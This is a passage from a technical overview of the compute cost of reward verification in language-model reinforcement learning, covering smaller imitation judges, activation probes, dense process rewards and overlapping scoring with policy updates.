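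**Smaller verifiers.** Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge in the first example with a 4-billion-parameter one trained to imitate it would cut scoring from 56% of the compute to 14%. But the saving isn't worthwhile if the smaller verifier's bad scores waste the rollouts, which take far more compute. In the coding experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a general-purpose reward model as large as their own brought the policy's accuracy to only 29.3%, compared with 37.0% with unit tests. Small judges that imitate larger ones can also fail late in training, as many of those trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores did.

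*PAIR* (2026) scores each step of an agent's work without a separate model, using two small probes that read activations the policy has already computed. Scoring 20,000 steps takes a few seconds, compared with about 2.8 GPU-hours for an AI judge. At the same rate, a judge would need over 100 GPU-hours for the 770,000 scores in what the paper calls a typical production-style run. The probes need some training beforehand, and they may become less accurate as the policy improves because reinforcement learning changes the activations they read.

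Process rewards based on completions require the policy to generate extra tokens. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that these tokens take less time than ordinary rollout tokens, because the policy doesn't train on them. Such rewards therefore use a larger share of a budget measured in tokens than of one measured in hours. The paper also tested a learned critic, which generates no tokens but increased training time by about a quarter.

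A judge can score finished rollouts while the policy is still generating the slower ones. *RRC* ran eight copies of its judge on eight GPUs and overlapped scoring with policy updates, which kept training time close to that of the standard pipeline. Overlapping saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation, and it can mean training on answers from a slightly older version of the policy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the systems that ran rollouts, reward evaluation and updates at the same time allowed rollouts from a policy up to two versions old.
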